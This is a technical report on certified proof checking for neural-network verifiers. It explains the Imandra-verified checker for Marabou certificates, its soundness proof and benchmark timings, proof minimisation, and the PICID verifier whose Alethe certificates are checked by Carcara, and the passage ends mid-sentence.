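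| f | Both bounds are 0, and f = 0 | The bounds have not changed |
| a | The bounds have not changed | Both bounds are 0, and a = 0 |
| Any other | The bounds have not changed | The bounds have not changed |

In the network from the previous section, y = |x|. The input x = −0.5 gives b₁ = −0.5, f₁ = 0 and a₁ = 0.5, which fits the inactive branch. The input x = 0.5 gives b₁ = 0.5, f₁ = 0.5 and a₁ = 0, which fits the active branch.

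Without the equation f − b − a = 0, a query could allow b = f = 0.5 and a = 0.3. These values satisfy f = ReLU(b), but b is too large for the inactive branch and a is too large for the active one. The split would miss this solution, and the checker could then confirm UNSAT for a satisfiable query.

Most of the formal work is proving facts that a pen-and-paper proof would not mention. The checker changes a bound by overwriting one entry in a list, so the team needed lemmas stating that the overwritten position then holds the new number and every other position still holds the old one. The team also defined "x lies within its bounds" as a chain of comparisons joined by "and", instead of as a claim about every position i, so Imandra did not have to work out which i to use at each step.

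Since a split changes only the bounds, any solution of the parent query also solves the query in at least one branch.

### The induction over the tree

A proof tree can have one leaf or a million, so the theorem needs an argument that works for trees of every size. The leaf result provides the starting point. For a node with two branches, the proof assumes that the theorem already holds for the subtrees and continues as follows:

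1. The checker accepted the node, so it must have accepted the split and both subtrees.
2. By assumption, neither branch has a solution.
3. Any solution of the query at the node would also solve one of the branches.
4. The query at the node therefore has no solution.

Repeating this argument from the leaves upwards eventually reaches the root, where the query is the one that Marabou received.

The bounds slightly complicate the induction. Each branch has its own bounds, so the induction must assume the theorem for each smaller tree with that branch's bounds rather than the root's. It therefore has to follow the checker's recursion, in which the tree and the bounds change together. Imandra derives this form of induction from the definition of the checking function, so the team didn't have to write it out.

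The hypotheses also have to remain true from one level to the next. The theorem would not apply to a branch whose lists of bounds had the wrong length. The lemma well_formed_preservation rules this out.

### What Imandra found and what people supplied

The instructions for proving the final theorem are short. Imandra expands two definitions, starts an induction, uses three named lemmas and completes the rest of the proof automatically. The instructions also disable seven definitions, including those of the checking function and the function that overwrites list entries. This probably keeps Imandra from expanding them into long list operations that it could no longer match to the lemmas.

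The proof of the polynomial Farkas lemma needs even less instruction. The user names the two lemmas about negative and non-negative values, then tells Imandra to finish automatically. In the output reproduced in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Imandra reduces the problem to a single goal and solves it by simplification, using six further lemmas that the user didn't name. The Imandra code marks some lemmas as rules for automatic use, so users don't have to name them each time.

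Imandra's developers describe its automation as an adaptation of the Boyer–Moore method to a typed, higher-order setting, where functions can take other functions as arguments. In this project, the automation found induction schemes, rewrote expressions and combined existing facts. People chose the representation, stated the intermediate lemmas and supplied hints where needed. The choice of representation mattered for the bounds, which involved simple mathematics but caused difficulty because two ways of traversing the same data didn't match.

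The proof of the polynomial Farkas lemma, including its supporting lemmas, is nearly 200 lines long. That count excludes the translation, the splits and the induction, which have their own modules. The paper also measures the work by the number of auxiliary lemmas, because these are the main way users guide Imandra's proof search. By either measure, people wrote much less than the prover generated.

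Someone who wants to use the theorem does not need to read all those lemmas, because Imandra should reject a false one (assuming that Imandra itself works correctly). The definitions in the theorem need closer reading, because Imandra could prove the theorem even if a definition were wrong. For example, if the definition of a solution accidentally required every variable to be positive, the theorem would still be true and provable, but an accepted certificate would no longer rule out violations with a negative input.

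### Soundness is not completeness

A useless checker that rejected every certificate would also satisfy the soundness theorem, because the theorem applies only when valid_proof returns true.

A completeness theorem would guarantee the converse, either that the checker accepts every correct certificate from Marabou or, more weakly, that every UNSAT query has at least one certificate the checker accepts. The team proved neither version in Imandra. In the 2024 preprint, Desmartin and colleagues showed on paper how a Farkas vector gives the multipliers that the polynomial lemma needs, which is a reason to expect the leaf test to accept good vectors. Tests provide more direct evidence, since the 2025 checker accepted the certificates for all 456 queries in the team's evaluation.

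The checker can still reject a leaf that has no solution. For example, a leaf might have the single equation x − b = 0, with x between −1 and 1 and the bounds 0.5 ≤ b ≤ 0. No b satisfies these bounds, so the leaf has no solution. This could happen if a query required a neuron's weighted sum to be at least 0.5 and the certificate then split on that neuron, since the inactive branch requires the sum to be at most 0.

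No Farkas vector passes the leaf test here, because none gives a negative maximum. With the multiplier 1, the largest value of x − b is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the multiplier −1, the largest value of −x + b is 1 + 0 = 1. Any other nonzero multiplier scales one of these values by a positive factor, and the multiplier 0 gives 0.

The polynomial lemma can handle this case. Adding the two inequalities for b gives (0 − b) + (b − 0.5) = −0.5, which is a valid refutation. But the checker chooses the multipliers for the bounds from the signs in the weighted sum, so it never uses both bounds of the same variable. A certificate could avoid this problem by first splitting on x at 0.25, since x can't equal b when x ≤ 0.25 and b ≥ 0.5, or when x ≥ 0.25 and b ≤ 0. The checker would accept both leaves, but Marabou would have to produce this less obvious tree.

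Bound-tightening lemmas are a more important example. In the paper's printed code, each node can carry a list of these lemmas, but the function doesn't use them. If a leaf depends on a bound from such a lemma, the test uses the older, looser bound and may reject the leaf. The paper reports that the team has implemented the lemmas in Imandra but not yet proved them sound. The theorem still holds when the function ignores them, but the checker can accept fewer certificates.

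### From the query to the network

The theorem does not refer to a network file or to the property a user wrote, so it does not rule out a query that misrepresents the network, for example through a wrong bound or a misread weight.

Suppose a file contains a network with two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), so its output is 2·ReLU(x). If the program that reads the file gets one sign wrong, the second neuron becomes ReLU(−x), and the query describes the earlier example, whose output is |x|. That query is UNSAT for outputs between 1.5 and 2, and the checker accepts its certificate. But for x = 0.8, the network in the file returns 1.6, which violates the property.

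Closing this gap would require a second theorem stating that whenever an input violates the property, the neuron values for that input are a solution of the query. The existing theorem rules out solutions of the query, so the two together would rule out violations in the network. The proof would have to cover the weights in the matrix and the bounds computed by propagating the input region through the network. It would not need to show that every solution of the query is a real violation, because extra solutions might stop Marabou from proving a true property but would not lead the user to trust a false one.

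The team plans to extend the theorem in this direction and then connect it to higher-level specification languages such as Vehicle, which translates one specification into forms that both verifiers and theorem provers can use. A compiler with its own correctness proof would translate the user's specification into the query, so users would not have to trust that step.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, explains where such a result would fit in a proof about a complete system. Her example is a car that follows another car and uses a network to control its acceleration. The aim is to prove that the distance between the cars always stays above 0. She divides the proof into three lemmas:

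1. The network satisfies a property stated in terms of its own numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with this property also behaves correctly once we add the conversions between its numbers and real-world quantities, such as distance and speed.
3. Any controller that behaves correctly in this sense keeps the whole system safe.

The Imandra theorem can help prove only the first lemma. Proving the others also requires describing how the software converts sensor readings and how the cars move. At the time of the paper, Vehicle could pass the first kind of task to Marabou and the third to Agda, a programming language that also serves as a theorem prover. Komendantskaya argues that Vehicle needs connections to more provers, especially those that can handle differential equations or probability.

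Even the first lemma can be hard to turn into a query. In the car example, the network has to brake hard enough whenever the distance is greater than v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B is a braking constant. Because this condition contains v², linear equations and bounds can't express it exactly. A user could cover the region with many small boxes and query Marabou on each, but would also need to prove that the boxes leave no gaps.

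## How fast the Imandra checker runs and what limits it

The soundness theorem covers proof trees of any size, but users also need the checker to finish in reasonable time. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* describes a test on two sets of queries. One set concerns a network with 137 ReLU neurons that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other concerns a robot navigation controller with 32 ReLU neurons. The team picked these sets because they contain many UNSAT queries that Marabou can solve quickly.

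Marabou solved every query and produced 293 certificates for collision avoidance and 213 for robot navigation. Some UNSAT queries have no certificate because Marabou settled them during preprocessing. The team kept only the certificates smaller than 5 MB, which left 276 for collision avoidance and 180 for robot navigation. The C++ checker and the Imandra checker both accepted all of them.

| Mean per query | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
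|---|---|---|
| Solving in Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Checking in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |
| Imandra checking ÷ solving | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Imandra checking ÷ C++ checking | about 8,000 | about 900 |

A user who wants to know how much longer a verified answer takes needs the ratio of checking time to solving time. Solving and checking together take 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone. The ratio of Imandra to C++ checking time measures the slowdown from replacing an unverified checker with a verified one. This ratio is approximate because the published C++ times have one significant digit. The Imandra checker took a little over three hours to check all 456 certificates, and the C++ checker took about six seconds.

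Half a minute per query is tolerable for small networks. But the averages exclude the 50 largest certificates, where speed matters most. Those 50 include almost one in six of the robot navigation certificates.

The paper suggests that Imandra's checking time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time whatever the size of the network, but says this needs more investigation. Two averages are weak evidence for it. It is also unclear why the C++ checker took ten times as long on the robot certificates as on the collision ones, while the Imandra checker took only 8% longer. A fixed overhead of about 20 seconds per certificate, for example for reading the file, would produce this pattern. So would longer lists in the larger network that happen to offset a smaller number of leaves, and the averages don't distinguish between the two explanations.

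### Earlier measurements

The 2024 version gave a very different ratio of checking time to solving time. Desmartin and colleagues ran it on 90 robot-navigation queries, which Marabou solved in about 0.92 seconds. Checking took about 0.05 seconds in C++ and about 106 seconds in Imandra, so the Imandra check took about 115 times as long as solving.

The drop from 115 to 4.8 comes partly from a faster checker, but probably also from a slower Marabou. For the 2025 test, the team switched off bound-tightening lemmas, which Marabou normally uses to shorten its search. 26.72 seconds is 29 times the 2024 solving time, but this comparison is only rough because the two tests used different queries and perhaps different machines.

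The 2023 prototype is the only version with published times for ACAS Xu. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* gives times for five tasks, with vectors stored either as plain lists or as sparse maps. In each case, the prototype either checked the bound-tightening lemmas or used them unchecked. The times below are in seconds:

| Network, property | C++, full check | Lists, lemmas unchecked | Lists, full check | Sparse maps, lemmas unchecked | Sparse maps, full check |
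|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9), 3 | 5.1 | 167 | 878 | 15 | 4,785 |
| (2, 9), 4 | 5.7 | 207 | 1,020 | 11 | 8,818 |
| (3, 7), 3 | 10.6 | 300 | 1,494 | 25 | 1,639 |
| (5, 7), 3 | 2.6 | 58 | 311 | 50 | 12,276 |
| (5, 9), 3 | 15.1 | 425 | 2,210 | 31 | 6,265 |

With lists, a full check took 121 to 180 times as long as in C++, and checking the lemmas took about four-fifths of that time. The fastest configuration, sparse maps with unchecked lemmas, took two to three times as long as C++ on four of the five tasks. This comparison understates the prototype's slowdown, because the C++ checker did check the lemmas.

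Sparse maps made a full check slower on every task. In the worst case, the check took 3.4 hours, while the C++ program took under three seconds. The paper's closing remark mistakenly reverses this, describing sparse maps as faster for full checks and slower otherwise.

### What makes the checker slow

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* hypothesizes that the gap comes mainly from exact arithmetic and from data structures chosen for ease of proof, but leaves a detailed analysis for later.

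The 2023 table supports the part about data structures. In the runs that did not check lemmas, the list and sparse-map versions stored the same numbers and used the same exact arithmetic, but the map version was 11 to 18 times faster on four tasks. Looking up the 400th entry takes 400 steps in a list and about nine in a map stored as a balanced search tree.

Lists also store every zero. The query for the collision network has at least three variables per neuron, so at least 411 in all. At each leaf, the polynomials for the bounds alone take up at least 822 lists of 412 numbers each. That is over 338,000 numbers, and at most two in each list are nonzero. Nobody has published how much time the 2025 program spends on these lists.

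No one has separately measured how much exact arithmetic slows the checker, which would require running the same program with floating-point numbers. Adding fractions can produce larger denominators (1/7 + 1/11 is 18/77), and a long calculation can produce denominators with hundreds of digits. The checker's design limits this growth because each leaf starts again from the original matrix, so its total is a sum of products of three numbers: a multiplier, a matrix entry and a bound. If each of these has at most 15 decimal places, the total has at most 45, however large the tree is. Numbers of that length are slower to add than floating-point numbers, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of thousands by themselves.

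The checker's speed may also depend on whether it runs as compiled OCaml or in Imandra's own reasoning environment, which the 2023 paper warns is not optimised for speed. The 2023 times are for compiled OCaml. The 2025 evaluation does not specify which the team used.

### How a bound-tightening lemma works

A small example shows what the team gave up by switching the lemmas off. Take a neuron with weighted sum b = 2i + j, where the inputs i and j lie between 0 and 1, and a network whose output is y = f − 2i. The equations are:

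(1) 2i + j − b = 0
(2) f − b − a = 0
(3) f − 2i − y = 0

Since i and j are never negative, neither is b. The neuron is therefore always active, so f = b and a = 0. The output is then y = 2i + j − 2i = j, which can't exceed 1, so a query that requires y to be between 1.5 and 3 is UNSAT.

The linear part of the query isn't enough to show this. Its bounds allow b, f and a to be anything from 0 to 3, so i = j = b = 0 with f = a = y = 3 satisfies all three equations. A bound-tightening lemma first derives b ≥ 0 from equation (1), then applies the rule that an active neuron has a ≤ 0. With a ≤ 0, the Farkas vector (1, −1, 1) gives the weighted sum j + a − y, whose largest value is 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so one leaf is enough.

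Without the lemma, the same vector gives 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is not a refutation. Marabou then has to split on the neuron and refute both cases, even though one is nearly empty.

Marabou has eight rules of this kind for ReLU, which Desmartin and colleagues list. In the notation used here, with c for any number that meets the condition:

| Known bound | New bound |
|---|---|
| f ≤ c | b ≤ c |
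| b ≥ 0 | a ≤ 0 |
| f ≥ c, with c > 0 | a ≤ 0 |
| a ≥ c, with c > 0 | f ≤ 0 |
| f ≥ c, with c < 0 | f ≥ 0 |
| b ≤ c, with c ≥ 0 | f ≤ c |
| a ≤ c | b ≥ −c |
| b ≥ c, with c ≤ 0 | a ≤ −c |

A checker has to confirm the known bound as well as the rule. In the 2024 version, it does so by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. To confirm b ≥ 0, it assumes −b > 0, subtracts equation (1), and adds 2i ≥ 0 and j ≥ 0:

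−(2i + j − b) + 2i + j − b = 0

At any solution, the equation would contribute 0, the bounds on i and j at least 0, and the assumption more than 0, so the total would have to be positive. But the total is 0. This is enough here because the assumption is a strict inequality, whereas a leaf needs a negative total.

### What is missing from the proof

Desmartin and colleagues report that Imandra proved all eight rules automatically, along with the version of the Farkas lemma that strict inequalities require. Their appendix gives two of the rules with the last inequality reversed. One of these is false as printed, so Imandra can't have proved it in that form. The 2025 paper describes the next step as proving that the program applies the rules correctly. This means proving that the program uses each new bound only in the part of the tree where that bound is valid, and that the soundness theorem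 still holds when bounds change in this way.

Until then, the verified function ignores any lemmas in a certificate. This can make it reject a good certificate, as with the total of 2.5 above, but can't make it accept a bad one, because the resulting looser bounds lose no solutions.

Using a lemma without checking it, however, can make the checker accept a false UNSAT result. Suppose the query asks for y between 0.5 and 3, which is SAT because i = 0 and j = 1 give y = 1. A certificate could include the false lemma f ≤ 0 and the Farkas vector (0, 0, 1). The weighted sum f − 2i − y would then be at most −0.5, so the leaf would pass. The 2023 prototype's faster mode would confirm this false UNSAT.

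### Why this keeps the checker to small networks

With lemmas turned off, the verifier may need a case split for every neuron that a lemma would have fixed, and twenty such neurons could mean a million leaves. In practice many branches end early, but the verifier still has to find a refutation for every leaf before the checker starts. If the user leaves the lemmas on, the Imandra checker may reject the leaves that depend on them.

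Even with lemmas, certificates for modest networks are large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) counts the vectors in Marabou's certificates, which contain one for each leaf and one for each lemma. ACAS Xu certificates averaged about 302,000 vectors. These networks have 300 neurons, so a query has at least 600 equations and each vector has at least 600 entries. Written out in full, an average certificate would contain over 180 million numbers, far more than the 5 MB limit in the Imandra test allows.

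### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear which ones the refutations will need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove the unneeded ones. When Marabou refutes a leaf, their method computes the weighted sum and identifies the bounds used in it. If a lemma supplied one of those bounds, the method keeps the lemma and repeats the analysis on the vector that justifies it. Each lemma may depend only on earlier ones, which rules out circular arguments. Once Marabou has finished with a part of the tree, it can delete the lemmas there that nothing depends on.

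A further step removes lemmas that a refutation uses but does not need. In the example, the lemma lowers the upper bound of a from 3 to 0, which lowers the total by 3. Without it, the total would rise from −0.5 to 2.5 and the refutation would fail. If the query required y to be between 4.5 and 5, the total would be −3.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it, so the lemma could be removed. When a refutation uses several lemmas, the method removes those with the smallest effect first, as long as the total stays negative. A variant first tries to remove the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas.

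The published pseudocode also removes a lemma when its effect exactly equals the margin. At a leaf, this would leave a total of 0, which an exact checker rejects. A strict comparison would fix this.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. The results for the variant they consider best are:

| Benchmark | Vectors per certificate | Change | C++ checking time | Change | Change in solving time |
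|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | −82% | 66.4 → 8.2 s | −88% | +8% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,493 | −69% | 13.8 → 2.8 s | −80% | +20% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 49,202 → 11,550 | −77% | 1,633 → 365 s | −78% | +10% |
| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 → 34,847 | −37% | 2.7 → 1.9 s | −29% | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | −69% | 0.32 → 0.11 s | −66% | +7% |
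| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 55,067 → 10,063 | −82% | 5.9 → 1.0 s | −84% | +8% |

Smaller certificates also save memory. With a 16 GB limit, Marabou originally ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. With the dependency analysis alone, it never ran out, and the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107.

None of this helps the Imandra checker yet. Minimisation removes lemmas and leaves the tree as it is, so it would have had nothing to remove in the 2025 test. It also keeps each leaf's Farkas vector, so a leaf that the Imandra checker rejects because a lemma is missing would still fail. Minimisation would help once the soundness proof covers lemmas. If a full check then took 150 times as long as in C++, as it roughly did in the 2023 prototype, minimisation would cut the time for an average ACAS Xu certificate from nearly three hours to 20 minutes. That is a guess based on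 an old version. Isac and colleagues plan to add lemma checking to the Imandra checker and measure the effect.

### A faster program or better certificates

The obvious change is to replace lists with sparse maps, which the 2023 times suggest could make leaf checks ten times faster. The slow full checks show that maps alone don't guarantee speed. The change would also require new proofs, because the existing ones are about lists. Keeping the list version as a reference and proving that the fast version always returns the same answer could limit that work, because the soundness theorem would then carry over to the fast version.

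Changes to the certificate need no new proof, because the theorem already covers every tree the checker might receive. Two proposals from December 2025 are at least partly changes of this kind. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes certificates made of exact fractions. A program can multiply a Farkas vector of fractions by a common denominator and divide out any common factor, so that (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) becomes (3, 2, 1), and then store only the nonzero entries. Multiplying the vector by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its total, so the Imandra checker would accept the integer version whenever it accepts the original. Integers would speed up part of the arithmetic, though the matrix and bounds may still contain fractions.

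Gokavarapu also proves that an unsolvable system of inequalities in d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many inequalities there are. This bound is useful for verifiers that add thousands of derived inequalities to a problem. It is likely to help Marabou less, because Marabou's vectors have one entry per equation. The collision network has roughly two equations and three variables per neuron, so its certificate vectors already have fewer than d + 1 entries.

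Another advantage of Marabou's format is that it tolerates small rounding errors. The proposed format requires the weighted inequalities to cancel exactly, but a floating-point solver's output is usually slightly off and must be converted into suitable fractions. With Marabou's format, the Imandra checker computes the multipliers for the bounds itself, so a small error in the Farkas vector only shifts the total. In the example, even (0.9, −1, 1) gives a total of −0.3 and still refutes the leaf.

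The companion proposal, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes a verifier that produces such certificates and reuses what it learns. For instance, if a refutation shows that two neurons can't both be active, the verifier can rule out that combination in the rest of its search. This could shorten solving, but a tree in the Imandra format would still need a leaf for each excluded case, with a copy of the earlier Farkas vector. Gokavarapu proves the design sound but only outlines how to test it on standard benchmarks, so its effect on solving and checking times is not yet known.

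## PICID: network certificates in a standard SMT format

A proof tree needs a refutation at every leaf, even when many leaves fail for the same reason. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether logical formulas about numbers and other data have solutions, avoid this repetition by recording a fact once and reusing it. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network verifier that does the same. PICID writes its certificates in Alethe, a format SMT solvers already use, so the checker needs nothing specific to neural networks.

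### How two solvers share the search

PICID combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver. SAT solvers work on formulas whose variables are either true or false, and look for values that make the whole formula true. PICID gives each neuron one such variable, which is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. CaDiCaL manages the case splits, while Marabou handles the equations and bounds:

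1. CaDiCaL asks Marabou which neuron to split on next, then assumes that this neuron is active or inactive.
2. Marabou updates the bounds and passes on any other neurons whose phase now follows.
3. If the linear part has no solution left, Marabou gives CaDiCaL a conflict clause. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which must be true.
4. CaDiCaL adds the clause to its formula, goes back to an earlier point and continues.

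The answer is SAT if Marabou finds a solution after every neuron has a phase. It is UNSAT if the clauses contradict one another.

PICID derives the conflict clause from the Farkas vector. The weighted sum uses one bound for each variable that remains in it, and PICID looks up where each bound came from. Bounds from the query add nothing to the clause. If a bound came from a case split, PICID adds the negation of that split to the clause. If it came from a bound-tightening lemma, PICID repeats the analysis on the lemma, using the method that Isac and colleagues developed to minimise Marabou's certificates.

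For example, the proof tree for the toy network at the start of this report had an unnecessary split on neuron 1. The two leaves where neuron 1 is active use no bound from that split. One yields the clause "neuron 2 is active" and the other yields "neuron 2 is inactive". These clauses contradict each other, so PICID could stop without checking the case where neuron 1 is inactive. The saving can be far greater on larger networks. If the search has fixed the states of 20 neurons but the refutation depends on only two of them, the clause rules out that pair of states for all 262,144 combinations of the other 18.

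PICID can also divide a hard query into subqueries and solve them in parallel. Each subquery has its own copy of CaDiCaL and Marabou, and all the workers write to one certificate file. If every subquery is UNSAT, one worker adds the steps that combine the results.

### Assumptions and steps

Alethe grew out of the format used by the SMT solver veriT. According to *Alethe* (2021), the first version appeared about ten years earlier, and other solvers had since begun to generate certificates in it. One of them is cvc5, which rechecked Marabou's rejected leaves in 2022. According to cvc5's *Proof format* page, its Alethe output supports linear arithmetic.

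An Alethe certificate is a list of assumptions and steps. Each assumption repeats a constraint from the problem. Each step derives a clause and names the rule and any earlier lines it uses. The last step derives the empty clause. A clause is true only if at least one of its statements is true, and the empty clause has no statements, so the assumptions must contradict one another.

The problem itself is a file in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. PICID writes every equation and every bound as a separate assertion, and each ReLU constraint as an if-then-else statement:

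```
(assert (ite (>= b 0.0) (= b f) (<= f 0.0)))
```

If b is at least 0, then f equals b. Otherwise, f is at most 0, and because the query also has the bound f ≥ 0, f must be 0.

PICID uses Alethe's la_generic rule for Farkas vectors. The rule takes a list of linear equations and inequalities, with a coefficient for each, and concludes that at least one of them is false. To check the step, a program multiplies each equation or inequality by its coefficient, adds the results, and checks that the sum is an impossible statement, such as −0.5 ≥ 0.

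Marabou's vectors contain coefficients only for the equations, so PICID computes the coefficients for the bounds from the weighted sum, as the Imandra checker does at a leaf. Isac and colleagues prove on paper that the total is then always the negative constant that the Farkas lemma guarantees. PICID does this step in exact arithmetic, although the rest of Marabou uses floating point. It also leaves out every equation and bound whose coefficient is 0.

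### The two leaves as clauses

The query about the network that computes |x| needed one split, on neuron 1, and had two leaves. In Alethe, the left leaf begins with this step, in which e5 stands for equation (5), u_f2 for f₂ ≤ 1 and l_y for y ≥ 1.5:

```
(step left1 (cl (not e5) (not (<= f1 0.0)) (not u_f2) (not l_y))
      :rule la_generic :args (1 1 1 1))
```

The symbol "cl" introduces a clause. Equation (5) and the two bounds are assumed true, so the only statement in the clause that can still hold is "f₁ is not at most 0". Resolution removes the other three statements. This rule combines two clauses when one contains a statement and the other contains its negation. For instance, it derives "q or r" from "p or q" and "not p or r".

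The whole refutation has eleven steps:

| Step | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b₁ ≥ 0, or f₁ ≤ 0 | ReLU constraint of neuron 1 |
| 2 | b₁ < 0, or b₁ = f₁ | ReLU constraint of neuron 1 |
| 3 | b₁ ≠ f₁, or equation (3) is false, or a₁ ≤ 0 | la_generic |
| 4 | b₁ < 0, or a₁ ≤ 0 | Steps 2 and 3, equation (3) |
| 5 | One of these is false: equation (5), f₁ ≤ 0, f₂ ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.5 | la_generic, left leaf |
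| 6 | f₁ > 0 | Step 5 and the assumptions |
| 7 | b₁ ≥ 0 | Steps 1 and 6 |
| 8 | One of these is false: equations (1) to (5), a₁ ≤ 0, a₂ ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.5 | la_generic, right leaf |
| 9 | a₁ > 0 | Step 8 and the assumptions |
| 10 | b₁ < 0 | Steps 4 and 9 |
| 11 | The empty clause | Steps 7 and 10 |

The left leaf reduces to the conclusion in step 7 that neuron 1 can't be inactive, except in the borderline case b₁ = 0. The right leaf reduces to step 10, which contradicts step 7.

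This proof no longer contains a tree. In Imandra, the team had to prove once, as a general theorem, that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every solution. Here, steps 1 to 4 prove this for neuron 1 from the definition of its ReLU constraint, and the checker checks them like any other steps.

### Lemmas and Boolean reasoning

A bound-tightening lemma can be proved with the same few rules. In the network from the previous section, with b = 2i + j and y = f − 2i, the lemma derives b ≥ 0 and then uses it to derive a ≤ 0. PICID would first use la_generic to derive the clause "2i + j − b = 0 is false, or i ≥ 0 is false, or j ≥ 0 is false, or b ≥ 0". To check this clause, a program assumes the opposite of all four parts, including b < 0, and combines them to get the contradiction 0 > 0. Resolution with the assumptions leaves b ≥ 0. A clause like step 4 of the table, "b < 0, or a ≤ 0", then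 gives a ≤ 0. The checker doesn't need Marabou's ReLU rules, because the certificate derives each new bound from the if-then-else statement.

The step only works because b < 0 is strict. The wording of la_generic in the Alethe specification has caused trouble here. One issue filed with the project, *la_generic unclear*, is about how to choose the comparison sign of the total. Another, *Possible mistake in `la_generic` definition*, is about the text making the sum of a strict and a non-strict inequality non-strict. A checker that followed the text literally would turn the total above into 0 ≥ 0, which is true, and would therefore reject a valid lemma. This mistake can't lead a checker to accept a bad step, but anyone who wants to prove an Alethe checker correct has to settle such details first.

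CaDiCaL's own conclusions reach the certificate through LRAT, a format for SAT solvers. Each line of an LRAT file contains a new clause and the numbers of the earlier clauses that it follows from. Pollitt, in *Efficient Certificate Checking*, gives an example with two variables and four clauses:

- Clauses 1 to 4 are "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q".
- Clause 5 is "p", from clauses 1 and 2.
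- Clause 6 is "q", from clauses 5 and 3.
- Clause 7 is the empty clause, from clauses 5, 6 and 4.

PICID can translate each such line directly into a resolution step. In *Efficient Proof Checking with LRAT in CADICAL (Work in Progress)*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) made CaDiCaL write LRAT because checking the older format, DRAT, often takes longer than solving the problem. LRAT files are larger, however. In one of Pollitt's examples, the DRAT file takes up 21 GB and the LRAT file 70 GB.

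PICID writes a Marabou lemma to the file only after the analysis of a refutation shows that the lemma is needed.

### Carcara, a careful checker without a soundness theorem

Isac and colleagues check PICID's certificates with Carcara, a program in the Rust language from SMITE, a research group at the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais in Brazil. It reads the problem file and the certificate, matches the assumptions against the problem and tests every step. According to its documentation, the result is one of three:

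- **valid:** Carcara checked every step and found no error.
- **invalid:** a step contains an error.
- **holey:** Carcara found no error, but the certificate has one or more holes, which are steps that it did not check.

Carcara does exact arithmetic, most of the rules it checks are small, and it has far less code than PICID, so Isac and colleagues trust it more than most verifiers, including their own. But nobody has formally verified Carcara. In slides on the program, Andreotti notes that the format has over 100 rules and that each one needed its own checking procedure. The refutation above uses only a few of these rules, so most bugs in Carcara would not affect it, but a bug in la_generic, in resolution or in the code that reads the files could.

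That risk is real. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) compared existing tools with verified checkers and found that some proof checkers accept certificates for satisfiable formulas.

Pollitt ranks ways of trusting a solver on five levels: running it, testing it, checking its certificates, checking them with a verified checker, and verifying the solver itself. Using Carcara reaches the third level, and using the Imandra checker reaches the fourth. However, the Imandra theorem doesn't cover bound-tightening lemmas yet, and supporting learned clauses would require a new certificate format and another proof. Isac and colleagues argue that this lack of support for basic optimisations limits verifiers that rely on the Imandra checker to small networks. Carcara can already check certificates with lemmas, learned clauses and the combined work of parallel solvers, because PICID expresses them all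 in Carcara's existing rules.

PICID's approach looks like the better starting point for verifying realistic networks. Its developers can change the search freely, as long as each new technique can be expressed in the same rules. A certificate in a shared format also isn't tied to one checker, since Isabelle/HOL can reconstruct Alethe certificates too.

### What PICID solved and what Carcara accepted

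Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks from the annual verification competition. Their main baseline was Marabou, extended to write Alethe certificates but without CaDiCaL. The solving time limit per query was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC (classifiers of handwritten digits) and 30 minutes for the other two. Each cell below gives the results for Marabou, PICID, and PICID with parallel solving on 16 cores, in that order. The times are means over the UNSAT queries that all methods solved.

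| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: 180 queries, 300 neurons | 82 / 95 / 110 | 522 / 226 / 128 | 395 / 114 / 288 |
| Cersyve: 20 queries, 64–198 neurons | 7 / 8 / 10 | 174 / 64 / 30 | 103 / 27 / 27 |
| SafeNLP: 1,080 queries, 128 neurons | 202 / 246 / 263 | 94 / 19 / 9 | 62 / 10 / 15 |
| MNIST_FC: 540 queries, 512–1,024 neurons | 165 / 209 / 215 | 343 / 75 / 50 | 8 / 3 / 8 |

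Clause learning alone made PICID 2.3 to 5 times as fast as the baseline on UNSAT queries. Running on sixteen cores made it only another 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast, so most of the gain comes from clause learning. The results on SAT queries are more mixed. Without parallel solving, PICID found 25 violations on MNIST_FC, while the baseline found 36.

When PICID ran without parallel solving, checking took between 4% and 56% as long as solving the same queries. The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as solving, but it was tested on other networks and with lemmas switched off. Parallel solving makes the certificates slower to check. Isac and colleagues suspect this is because the workers run without exchanging derived facts, so the combined file contains several derivations of similar facts. They ran Carcara on a single thread, although it can check steps in parallel.

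The PICID paper doesn't report certificate sizes. The nearest figure is for Marabou's own format, where an average ACAS Xu certificate still had about 53,000 vectors after minimisation. An Alethe version would need a step for each vector, with every equation and bound that the vector uses, so the files are probably large. With parallel solving, 11 of the 110 ACAS Xu certificates exceeded Carcara's time or memory limit, even with 64 GB of memory.

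Isac and colleagues state that over 99% of PICID's certificates passed. The results with parallel solving show what this percentage leaves out:

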